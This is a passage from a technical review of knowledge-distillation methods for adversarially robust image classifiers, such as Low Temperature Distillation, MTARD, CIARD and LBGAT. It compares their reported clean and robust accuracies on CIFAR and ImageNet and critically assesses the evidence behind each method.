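| | LTD | 62.40% | 36.82% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | Earlier model | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| | LTD | 68.10% | 42.08% |

Robust accuracy rose in every pair, by between 0.7 and 3.9 points. In Goldblum and colleagues' appendix, an ordinary teacher with no outside data did not improve robustness. LTD's teacher had no outside data either, but LTD used its outputs differently, in the clean term of the loss at a chosen temperature, and Chen and Lee used much larger students.

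The ImageNet gain is the largest and the least certain. Chen and Lee plausibly attribute it to ImageNet's many ambiguous photographs, but they took the earlier models' scores from the RobustBench leaderboard. Another group had trained those models for a study of transfer learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the soft labels. CIFAR-100 gives better evidence. On the same architecture, LTD raised AWP's robust accuracy by 2.3 points and its clean accuracy by 3.9 points, although the AWP score also comes from the leaderboard.

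These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and Lee's best CIFAR-10 result, 58.19% with a larger WRN-34-20, beat every RobustBench entry in their comparison, which excluded models trained on extra images. By 2025, Lee and Chung could download a model with 73.71% from the same leaderboard. Researchers have since also used LTD's students as robust teachers for other networks.

### How much the soft labels contribute

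A series of runs with different teacher temperatures, all with TRADES and WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, gives a better idea of where LTD's gain comes from:

| Teacher temperature | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 2 | 84.96% | 54.90% |
| 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 8 | 85.23% | 54.63% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
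| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

Robust accuracy was highest, at 55.09%, with a temperature of 5. (Chen and Lee report this student's clean accuracy as 86.20% in this experiment and 85.63% in their main results.) But a temperature of 1 already gave 1.3 of the 2.0 points gained over TRADES. Chen and Lee note that CIFAR-10 classifiers are so confident that their outputs at this temperature are nearly one-hot. Such small departures from the label seem unlikely to account for most of the gain.

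Some of the gain probably comes from other changes to the training. LTD's attack maximizes the cross-entropy with the label, while the original TRADES attack maximizes the KL divergence between the student's outputs on the clean and adversarial images. Chen and Lee cite earlier work in which this change alone improved TRADES. The gain from raising the temperature from 1 to 5 is a fairer measure of what softness contributes. It is 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.7 points of clean accuracy.

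It is also unclear how much of that depends on the teacher's knowledge. Label smoothing, an older technique, softens targets without a teacher by taking a little probability from the correct class and spreading it evenly over the others. Chen and Lee argue that a teacher's output is better because it keeps the relations between classes, for example that an automobile is more like a truck than like a frog. Their argument is reasonable, but none of their tables includes a run with label smoothing.

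The runs that combine LTD with AWP and vary $\beta$ are more encouraging. One concern from the first section was that an accurate teacher's soft labels might act like a lower $\beta$. On CIFAR-10, LTD at $\beta=3$ reached 87.66% clean and 56.39% robust accuracy, compared with 85.36% and 56.17% for AWP alone. On CIFAR-100, it reached 66.67% and 30.63%, compared with 60.38% and 28.86%. Soft labels could therefore raise a student's clean accuracy by up to about six points and still leave it slightly more robust than the baseline, which changing $\beta$ alone would not normally achieve.

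### What goes wrong at high temperatures

A weak test can easily miss the sudden failure between temperatures of 10 and 15. Chen and Lee report that the students trained at the highest temperatures resisted nearly 100% of the attacks they met during training, but AutoAttack fooled them on every image. Chen and Lee diagnose gradient masking, meaning that the students had learned to make the training attack fail without learning to classify attacked images correctly. These students' clean accuracy of 94.72% was also suspicious, because it was about as high as the ordinarily trained teacher's and well above that of any student that resisted AutoAttack.

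Softer targets also let an attack succeed at a smaller divergence, as the earlier three-class example showed. To see how strongly temperature affects this, suppose there are ten classes, the teacher's logit is 15 for the correct class and 0 for each of the others, and the student has learned to reproduce the teacher's soft label on the clean image. The last column gives the smallest adversarial term, before multiplying by $\beta$, at which an attack could make another class as probable as the correct one.

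| Target | Correct class | Each other class | Smallest divergence at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 100% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Soft label, $T=5$ | 69.1% | 3.4% | 0.364 |
| Soft label, $T=15$ | 23.2% | 8.5% | 0.035 |

At $T=15$, an attack that changes the student's answer incurs about a twentieth of the penalty it would with a one-hot label. If $\beta$ remains at 6, the loss hardly penalises a student that is easy to fool. Chen and Lee attribute the collapse to high temperatures giving probability to classes unrelated to the image. Both effects get worse as the temperature rises, but neither alone explains why the collapse is so abrupt.

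To find a good temperature, Chen and Lee train substitute models on clean images alone, with soft labels at various temperatures. The temperature at which clean accuracy drops below a threshold becomes the upper limit. They then search below that limit for the value that minimises the LTD loss. On ImageNet, where a classifier's predictions are less confident, the teacher's unscaled outputs may already be soft enough. They suggest a separate temperature for each image as future work, since an unambiguous image doesn't need a softer label.

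### Why defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, also trained a student on an ordinary network's soft labels. It seemed to stop attacks almost completely until Carlini and Wagner broke it. Chen and Lee trace the failure to the student's temperature, which was high during training but 1 when the student was used.

Suppose the student trains at a temperature of 20 and learns to give "cat" 95% and "dog" 5%. Its raw logits must then differ by $20\ln 19 \approx 59$. At a temperature of 1, the same logits give "dog" a probability of about $3\times10^{-26}$, and standard floating-point arithmetic rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1.

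This is the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found in other defences. With $z_i$ for the student's logits and $p_i$ for its probabilities, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Since $p_y$ is 1 and every other probability is practically 0, the whole expression vanishes. But the student's decision boundaries are as close to the images as before, and an attacker can find them by dividing the logits by 20 again, or by attacking the logits directly, as Carlini and Wagner did.

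LTD avoids this because the student's temperature never changes, so its logits keep the scale they had in training. The student also trains on attacked images, which defensive distillation didn't require. These precautions work only when the teacher's temperature is moderate, and they failed for the students trained with teacher temperatures of 15 and 20.

### A robust teacher in the clean term

Chen and Lee also tried an adversarially trained teacher instead of the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the student's clean accuracy fell below 82%, which they call "generally unacceptable". They conclude that robust teachers would need more work to be suitable for LTD.

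They don't report how robust that student was, so the result shows that a robust teacher lowers the student's clean accuracy, but not whether an ordinary teacher is better for robustness. The lower accuracy is unsurprising, because the clean term trains the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs on clean images, and an adversarially trained teacher misclassifies many more of them. Several groups have tried to get both clean accuracy and robustness by using an ordinary teacher together with a robust one.

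### Self-trained teachers and weight averaging

In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) aim to prevent robust overfitting, which is usually handled by stopping training early. They first train two teachers with the student's architecture, one normally and one adversarially. The student's loss is then a weighted sum of the usual adversarial training loss, a distillation loss with the robust teacher, and a distillation loss with the ordinary one (AI-SCHOLAR, *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*). They also use stochastic weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over many points late in training to produce the final network.

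Across five datasets, Chen and colleagues report that three changes together raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points but robust accuracy by only 0.22 to 2.03 points. They ruled out gradient masking by testing the students on attacks made against other models.

Dong and colleagues tested one of those changes alone. They trained a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a robust teacher of the same architecture, without an ordinary teacher or weight averaging. The target for each attacked image mixes the teacher's output on it, at temperature $T$, with the one-hot label. Chen and colleagues had suggested a temperature of 2 and an equal mix. Dong and colleagues compared these settings with values tuned automatically on held-out attacked images. "Best" is the point in training with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and "last" is the end of training.

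| Training | Best: clean / robust | Last: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one-hot labels | 82.67% / 47.35% | 84.91% / 41.42% |
| Robust teacher, $T=2$, 50% soft label | 82.89% / 48.76% | 85.49% / 46.33% |
| Robust teacher, $T=1.47$, 80% soft label | 84.26% / 49.05% | 84.47% / 48.80% |

With the suggested values, the robust teacher raised the best robust accuracy by 1.4 points, well within the range of gains that Chen and colleagues report for their whole method, but raised clean accuracy at that point by only 0.2 points. The robust teacher could therefore account for most of the gain in robustness, while most of the gain in clean accuracy probably came from the ordinary teacher, weight averaging, or both. This is only suggestive, because the comparison is between two papers with different training set-ups. Dong and colleagues also mention that adding weight averaging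 and ordinary teachers to their method improved it further.

The table also shows how overfitting affects clean accuracy. With one-hot labels, clean accuracy was still rising when robust accuracy began to fall, so stopping early meant giving up 2.2 points of clean accuracy. With the tuned soft labels, robust accuracy fell only 0.25 points after its peak, so there was little reason to stop early. Part of a two-teacher method's gain in clean accuracy over early stopping may therefore come from being able to train longer.

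### MTARD and its balanced successor

Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD), from 2022, gives each teacher its own images. If $q_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary teacher and $q_{\text{rob}}$ the robust one, the student minimises

$$\alpha\,D\big(q_{\text{std}}(x),\,p(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,D\big(q_{\text{rob}}(x'),\,p(x')\big)$$

The attack raises the student's cross-entropy with the label. The ordinary teacher never receives an attacked image, and the loss contains no labels.

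To keep one teacher from dominating the other, MTARD adjusts $\alpha$ during training, giving more weight to the teacher whose loss has fallen less from its starting value. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) extends this method to B-MTARD, which also adjusts the teachers' temperatures. An ordinary teacher is typically much more confident than a robust one, so its targets are sharper at equal temperatures. B-MTARD adjusts the temperatures until both teachers' outputs have similar entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

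The ideal test of what the ordinary teacher adds would remove it and change nothing else. The nearest published comparison is with RSLAD, which uses the same robust teacher for both clean and attacked images. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested all these methods and their own in *CIARD*. For CIFAR-10, the ordinary teacher was a ResNet-56 with 93.18% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD, and the robust teacher was a TRADES WRN-34-10 with 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.86% under PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

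| Method | Teachers | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 83.00 / 52.35 | 77.95 / 49.06 | 57.75 / 28.05 | 55.41 / 23.33 |
| RSLAD | Robust | 83.99 / 53.94 | 83.20 / 53.25 | 58.25 / 31.19 | 59.01 / 30.19 |
| MTARD | Both | 87.36 / 50.83 | 89.26 / 44.16 | 64.30 / 24.95 | 67.01 / 25.14 |
| B-MTARD | Both | 88.20 / 51.68 | 89.09 / 47.56 | 65.08 / 28.50 | 66.13 / 28.47 |
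| CIARD | Both | 88.87 / 51.70 | 89.51 / 47.67 | 65.73 / 28.05 | 66.72 / 27.02 |

In all four settings, the methods with an ordinary teacher had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than RSLAD. MTARD gained 3.4 to 8.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.1 to 9.1 points of robust accuracy. Better balancing in B-MTARD reduced the loss to 1.7 to 5.7 points. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) similarly finds that MTARD has high clean accuracy but "is seldom the most robust".

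This is compatible with LTD, in which an ordinary teacher improved robustness, because the teacher's soft labels replace one-hot labels in LTD but replace a robust teacher's soft labels on the same clean images in MTARD. Together, the results suggest that an ordinary teacher's soft labels are slightly better for robustness than one-hot labels and clearly worse than a robust teacher's, but are the best of the three for clean accuracy. The below-82% student in Chen and Lee's experiment fits this pattern.

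The choice of measure can hide the loss of robustness. Papers on two-teacher methods often rank them by "weighted robustness", the average of clean and robust accuracy. On this measure, MTARD's ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is level with RSLAD's, at about 69%, although an attacker would fool it three percentage points more often. Testing with a weak attack can also hide the loss. The MTARD student was ahead of RSLAD's by 61.20% to 60.41% under FGSM, a single-step attack, but behind by 50.83% to 53.94% under a 20-step attack.

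### Conflicting teachers

Lu and colleagues argue that the two teachers' objectives conflict, and that this prevents the student from learning well from either. Under the MTARD loss, for example, if the ordinary teacher assigns "cat" a probability of 95% on a clean picture and the robust teacher assigns it 50% on the attacked version, the student can match both only if its output changes within the perturbation budget. Sometimes the robust teacher is wrong, and then the student would have to change its predicted class. TRADES and LTD don't have this problem, because their adversarial term takes its target from the student's own clean output.

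Their evidence for the conflict is less convincing than their argument. They cite MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, where B-MTARD was 0.95 points more robust than MTARD under FGSM but 0.17 points less accurate on clean images. But in their tables, B-MTARD improved on both measures with ResNet-18. The comparison with RSLAD is much stronger evidence.

Their remedy, Cyclic Iterative Adversarial Robustness Distillation (CIARD), keeps the two MTARD terms and adds a "push" term. The attack now searches for images on which the outputs of the student and the ordinary teacher differ most. On attacked images that the ordinary teacher misclassifies, the push term moves the student's output away from that teacher's. If the ordinary teacher classifies an attacked cat as a dog, the push term moves the student away from "dog", and the robust teacher determines the direction. Like Helper-based Adversarial Training,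 CIARD uses the non-robust network's mistakes.

CIARD also retrains the robust teacher. Lu and colleagues noticed that this teacher performed worse as the student improved and the attacks on the student changed. They keep the robust teacher fixed for the first 50 of 300 epochs, then train it at a very low learning rate to classify the current attacked images correctly.

An ablation with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 removed these additions but kept both teachers. Robust accuracy here is measured under a second version of PGD, which gives slightly higher scores.

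| Version | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 87.76% | 53.84% |
| Retrained robust teacher | 88.63% | 54.03% |
| Retrained robust teacher and push term | 88.86% | 54.54% |

Retraining the robust teacher and adding the push term both had small effects. The first mostly helped clean accuracy, and the second mostly helped robustness, by half a point. Lu and colleagues report average improvements of 3.53 points against attacks and 5.87 on clean images. But compared with B-MTARD, the closest competitor, CIARD's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by 0.02 and 0.11 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.45 and 1.45 on CIFAR-100. CIARD was less robust in all four settings than RSLAD with the robust teacher alone.

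Lu and colleagues also found that the ordinary teacher's robust accuracy rose during training, although they had frozen its weights, and took this as a sign that the push term was working. But a frozen network can't become more robust. Its accuracy rose because the attacked images produced later in training fooled it less often, and it would still fail against an attack aimed at it directly.

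## Clean logits as the target for attacked images

In TRADES and Low Temperature Distillation, the target for an attacked image is the student's own output on the clean version. An ordinary teacher can supply that target instead. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with soft labels, and their MobileNetV2 students were less robust than the same network after plain adversarial training. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) got better results from the same idea. It used a much larger student, matched logits instead of probabilities, and in its main version trained the teacher alongside the student.

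### The two losses

Let $v(x)$ be the teacher's logits on the clean image, $z(x')$ the student's logits on the attacked image, and $K$ the number of classes. Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (BGAT) first trains the teacher on clean images and freezes it. The student then starts from random weights and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\,\big\|z(x')-v(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

This is the student's whole loss, with no label and no term for clean images. Cui and colleagues still expect the student to be accurate on clean images, because the attack searches for the worst point near $x$, and a student that classifies that point correctly should also classify $x$ correctly.

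In the learnable version (LBGAT), both networks start from random weights, and the teacher also has to fit the true labels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\,\big\|z(x')-v(x)\big\|_2^2 + \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,\mathrm{softmax}(v(x))\big)\Big]$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. A ten-step PGD attack on the student, guided by the true labels, produces $x'$.
2. The teacher processes the clean images and the student processes the attacked ones.
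3. The squared error between their logits updates the student.
4. The same squared error, plus the teacher's cross-entropy with the labels, updates the teacher.

The squared error therefore pulls the two networks towards each other. An idealised case shows how far the teacher might move. If its logits for one image were free to take any value, they would settle where

$$v(x) = z(x') + \tfrac{K}{2}\big(y-\mathrm{softmax}(v(x))\big)$$

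with $y$ as a one-hot vector. Suppose there are ten classes and an attack leaves the student completely undecided, with equal logits for all of them. The teacher would then give the correct class 56%, whereas a teacher trained on labels alone would go to nearly 100%. (With a hundred classes it would be 87%, because averaging over more classes weakens the pull.) So the teacher becomes less confident about the images that the student finds hardest to defend. This resembles the separate temperature for each image that Chen and Lee suggested as future work, although a real teacher can't adjust its output on one image without affecting others.

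The two networks need their own weights. When Cui and colleagues made them share convolutional layers and kept only the normalisation layers separate, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 27.05% to 24.02% under AutoAttack and from 70.03% to 64.89% on clean images.

### Squared error, KL divergence and labels

An ablation on CIFAR-10 varied the student's loss. The student was a WRN-34-10, the co-trained teacher was a ResNet-18, and the attack was 20-step PGD at about 8/255.

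| Student's loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.82% | 52.87% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| Squared error to the teacher's logits | 88.22% | 57.55% |
| Squared error plus cross-entropy with the label | 88.35% | 55.50% |
| KL divergence in place of squared error | 88.00% | 56.10% |

Adding cross-entropy with the one-hot label to the squared-error loss lowered robust accuracy by two points. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the student does best when it inherits the teacher's class boundary unchanged. But the two terms also conflict in a simpler way, because cross-entropy always falls as the correct class's logit rises, while squared error is smallest when the logit matches the teacher's finite value. This conflict exists even on images that the student already classifies correctly.

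KL divergence cost about a point and a half. According to Cui and colleagues, it makes the two networks' output distributions agree, whereas squared error makes their boundaries agree. That can't be the whole reason, because a student that matched the teacher's probabilities everywhere would have the same boundaries too. The losses differ in how they treat an imperfect match. Take a teacher with logits of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck, and two students that both get some of this wrong:

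| Student's logits (cat, dog, truck) | Mistake | Sum of squared errors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8, 0) | Answers "dog" | 32 | 3.85 |
| (8, 0, 4) | Right answer, but ranks truck above dog | 32 | 0.07 |

Squared error penalises both mistakes equally, while KL divergence barely penalises the second, so a student trained with squared error has to learn how the teacher ranks the unlikely classes.

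Squared error on logits has also done well in ordinary distillation, where *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh et al., 2021) found that it outperformed KL divergence. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian et al., 2024) later proved that KL divergence is equivalent to a weighted squared error plus cross-entropy with soft labels. It also found that the asymmetry of KL divergence can leave the squared-error part without effect in distillation.

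The case against KL divergence is weaker for adversarial training. The 2020 paper lists LBGAT on CIFAR-10 twice with what should be the same loss, at 57.55% and 56.60%. The runs may differ in the attack used during training, but the one-point gap makes the KL result hard to rely on. *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) kept the squared error and added a KL term with a weight of 30. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.80% to 53.87% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.35% to 85.87%. *D2R* also used the teacher in the training attack, to search for images on which the student's output diverges most from the teacher's output on the clean image. This added 0.6 points of robustness to an otherwise identical run.

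### Frozen and co-trained teachers

Cui and colleagues compared the two versions under 20-step PGD, again with WRN-34-10 students. The frozen teacher was an ensemble of a WideResNet and an InceptionResNetV2, and the co-trained teacher was a ResNet-18.

| Teacher | CIFAR-10 clean / robust | CIFAR-100 clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain adversarial training) | 86.82% / 52.87% | 60.90% / 27.46% |
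| Frozen ensemble | 89.00% / 55.40% | 67.72% / 30.20% |
| Co-trained ResNet-18 | 87.08% / 56.60% | 66.29% / 34.30% |

Both teachers improved clean and robust accuracy. The frozen ensemble gave the higher clean accuracy, and the co-trained ResNet-18 gave the higher robust accuracy, by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. The teachers differ both in size and in whether they train with the student, so the experiment can't show whether a large, accurate teacher is worse for robustness than a small one.

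Two later experiments kept the teacher's size fixed. In *D2R*, a ResNet-18 that trained with the student produced a more robust student than a pretrained, frozen ResNet-18 did. In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the teacher alongside the student in both arms of their test, but in one arm they stopped the shared squared error from updating the teacher. The student was more robust when the error did update the teacher, even though those updates lowered the teacher's clean accuracy. These experiments are good evidence that letting the teacher adapt to the student helps, but they don't show whether size also matters. A later section covers other evidence on size.

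*AdaGAT* also strengthens the adaptation by adding a second squared error, with weight $\lambda$, that updates only the teacher. Before weighting, this term gives the teacher the same gradient as the shared term, so adding it multiplies the gradient that moves the teacher toward the student by $1+\lambda$. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 52.23% for LBGAT, and AdaGAT reached 52.50% at $\lambda=1$, 53.71% at $\lambda=2$ and 53.49% at $\lambda=3$. The benefit is small and stops growing once the teacher follows the student too closely.

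All the comparisons between frozen and adapting teachers used PGD. None of these papers reports AutoAttack results for a frozen teacher, and the choice of attack makes a large difference for LBGAT.

### Gains in accuracy and gains in robustness

Cui and colleagues also combined LBGAT with TRADES by adding the TRADES adversarial term, with weight $\beta$, to the student's loss. At $\beta=0$ the student's loss is only the squared error. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

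| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 88.64 / 49.14 / 48.11 | 62.37 / 25.31 / 22.24 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.92 / 56.61 / 52.64 | 56.50 / 30.93 / 26.87 |
| LBGAT, $\beta=0$ | 88.22 / 57.55 / 52.86 | 70.03 / 33.01 / 27.05 |
| LBGAT, $\beta=6$ | 81.98 / 57.78 / 53.14 | 60.43 / 35.50 / 29.34 |

On CIFAR-100, LBGAT without the TRADES term was 13.5 points more accurate on clean images than TRADES at $\beta=6$, but its lead in robustness was 2.1 points under PGD and only 0.2 under AutoAttack. Adding the TRADES term reduced the lead on clean images to 3.9 points and raised the lead under AutoAttack to 2.5. On CIFAR-10, LBGAT with the TRADES term led by only 0.5 points in robustness, and its clean accuracy fell below that of TRADES.

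Even these leads depend on how well TRADES was trained. On CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, other papers report between 53.08% and 54.31% for TRADES under AutoAttack, which roughly matches or exceeds both versions of LBGAT. On CIFAR-100, Yang, Kong and Kim's TRADES models averaged 62.23% clean and 29.07% robust accuracy. Compared with those models, LBGAT at $\beta=6$ has no clear advantage, and at $\beta=0$ it gains about eight points of clean accuracy and loses two of robustness. That is still a good tradeoff compared with lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 1 in TRADES, which gained 5.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.6 of robustness. But these results only weakly support the claim that a non-robust teacher makes the student more robust.

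Attacks transferred from other models give similar results. When Cui and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-100 models with images made to fool an ordinary network, LBGAT scored 68.35% and TRADES 55.52%. Each score is within two points of that model's clean accuracy, so LBGAT's lead here comes mostly from its higher accuracy on clean images. Direct attacks lowered accuracy far more than transferred ones, as expected if gradient masking is not protecting the models.

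### Does the student inherit the teacher's boundary?

The loss trains the student to keep the teacher's output for a clean image even on attacked versions of that image that change the teacher's own output. The student can't literally inherit the clean model's class boundary, which is how Cui and colleagues explain their results. An ordinary WRN-34-10 in their tests scored 95.80% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack, so its boundary passes within the perturbation budget of practically every image it classifies correctly. A student with that boundary would have no robustness either.

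They also offer a looser, more plausible version. An ordinary network may confuse a dog with a cat, and some dogs look like cats. An adversarially trained network may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence, because attacks can push an image towards any class. The student can learn from the teacher's logits which confusions are reasonable. This fits the advantage of squared error, which preserves the ranking of unlikely classes. Cui and colleagues also offer as evidence plots in which LBGAT's classes form clearer clusters than those of TRADES, but such plots can't show where the clusters came from.

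*Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method in which the student receives only the teacher's most probable class for each clean image, as a hard label. The teacher is again a ResNet-18 that trains at the same time as the student. This is a partial test, because if the class decisions were what mattered, the method should work about as well as LBGAT.

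| Method (CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10) | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.17% | 51.69% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.20% |
| Hard labels from the teacher | 89.16% | 49.20% |

The hard labels gave the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness, 2.5 points below plain adversarial training. Hard labels also pass no gradient back to the teacher, so the gap to LBGAT reflects the missing feedback as well as the missing logits. Still, the result suggests the teacher's decisions alone can't account for LBGAT's robustness.

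*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) proposes a different mechanism, based on features that adversarial training fails to learn. Suppose a network can recognise a car by its wheels or its headlights, and most pictures show both but some show only one. A network that already recognises wheels can always reduce its clean error by learning headlights. Under attack, though, its new response to headlights is fragile and gives the attacker another way to change the output, even on pictures that show both features. In the paper's simplified model, learning the second feature can therefore raise the total robust error at first, and adversarial training then does not push the network to learn it. A clean teacher has learned both features, and its outputs can guide the student towards the one it missed.

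The argument explains why clean accuracy would rise more than robustness. But Zhou and Pei show only that the incentive disappears for some values of their model's parameters. They also support the argument with visualisations of what trained networks respond to, but these are suggestive at best.

### Smaller students

Zhou and Pei's more useful contribution is a test of student size. They trained students of two sizes on CIFAR-10, using several distillation methods with an ordinary teacher. These methods included ARD and RSLAD, which normally use a robust teacher. They measured robust accuracy under PGD.

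| Method | WRN-34-10 clean / robust | ResNet-18 clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.84% / 56.83% | 83.92% / 51.71% |
| LBGAT | 88.70% / 59.64% | 77.85% / 45.80% |
| ARD | 88.84% / 58.22% | 80.11% / 48.60% |
| RSLAD | 87.91% / 60.46% | 86.93% / 46.00% |
| Low Temperature Distillation | 84.42% / 58.80% | 80.85% / 50.80% |

Every method was more robust than plain adversarial training with the large student and less robust with the small one. Zhou and Pei conclude that an ordinary teacher's outputs are good targets but too difficult for a small network to reproduce under attack. This would also explain why Goldblum and colleagues saw no benefit with MobileNetV2.

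Liang and colleagues had already run LBGAT with a ResNet-18 student, and their results agree only in part. The student reached 85.28% clean and 47.29% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.50% and 47.67% for plain adversarial training. Robustness again did not improve, but clean accuracy rose by nearly two points instead of falling by six. The two groups used the same method and student architecture, so the difference of more than seven points between their clean accuracies must come from the training set-up. The lack of a robustness gain is the safer conclusion because both groups found it.

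Softer targets seem to help small students. Zhou and Pei's method uses KL divergence to match the student's output on the attacked image to an ordinary teacher's softened output on the clean one. It adds a TRADES-like term and starts the student from the teacher's weights. On CIFAR-10, raising the teacher's temperature from 1 to 5 increased clean accuracy from 81.64% to 83.45% and accuracy under PGD from 53.40% to 56.81%. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 student reached 51.87%, versus 48.72% for TRADES and 42.68% for LBGAT in the same tests. Zhou and Pei's plain adversarial training baseline scored 43.77%, about four points below Liang and colleagues' figure, so some of the baselines may be undertrained, though that wouldn't affect the temperature comparison.

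### Matching logits on clean images only

Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training, Liang and colleagues' own method, also matches a teacher's logits by squared error, but on the clean image. The true label remains the target for the attacked one:

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\big\|z(x)-v(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The second term penalises the student for giving any single wrong class a high probability. The teacher is the weakly robust network mentioned earlier. A separate robust network helps set each image's budget. Images that this network misclassifies get a budget of zero, and the rest get 5/255, 10/255 or 15/255, depending on the size of its highest logit for the image.

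With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 85.32% accuracy on clean images and 48.49% under AutoAttack. It matched LBGAT's clean accuracy in the same tests and was 1.2 points more robust. The changes to the budget and the label term could account for some of this difference. When Liang and colleagues varied only the weight of the teacher's term, values of 1/4 and 1/8 improved both measures, while a weight of 1 reduced robustness. They also tried four teachers, and the more robust and less accurate teachers produced more robust and less accurate students.

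## Clean features as the target

Matching logits or class probabilities restricts the student to the teacher's list of classes. DINOv2 has no such list, and CLIP's depends on the phrases a user supplies. A student can still learn from these models if the loss compares features, which the networks compute before any classification. The target is again the teacher's output on the clean image, but features contain much more of what the teacher has encoded about the image than class scores do, including some information that an attacker can exploit.

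### Features compared with class scores

Let $h(x)$ be the student's features and $h^t(x)$ the teacher's. The simplest worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|h(x')-h^t(x)\big\|_2^2$$

A classifier usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. If the teacher and student use the same weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, the gap between the logits of classes $j$ and $k$ can differ between the two networks by at most

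$$\|w_j-w_k\|_2\;\big\|h(x')-h^t(x)\big\|_2$$

A student that closely matches the teacher's clean features will mostly give the teacher's clean answers even under attack, including for classes added later. But a student can match the teacher's answers without matching its features. It could match all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier while ignoring the lighting and the background, whereas matching the 768 numbers that CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder outputs might require it to encode both. This makes matching features harder, especially for a small student.

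The two vectors must also have the same length, or the loss needs a projection from one to the other. Self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, usually train with a small network on top called a projection head. *ProFeAT* (2024) puts the teacher's pretrained head on both teacher and student, freezes it, and compares the two networks' projected outputs on clean images. Another method for unlabelled images, *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022), uses the features of a frozen, non-robust encoder directly as targets for adversarial training.

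### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

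$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. (The original definition allows other kinds of perturbation too.)

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network put it in a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images scored 63.3% on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing would score 10%. When every class had a fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, the score was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained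 patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed an unrelated image until its last-layer features in a standard network matched those of a training image. They gave the result the training image's label, though it still looked mostly like the unrelated image. Networks trained normally on such images had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. When the images were matched to an adversarially trained network's features instead, the new networks were fairly robust, even without adversarial training of their own. A standard network's features therefore contain a lot of information that is predictive but fragile.

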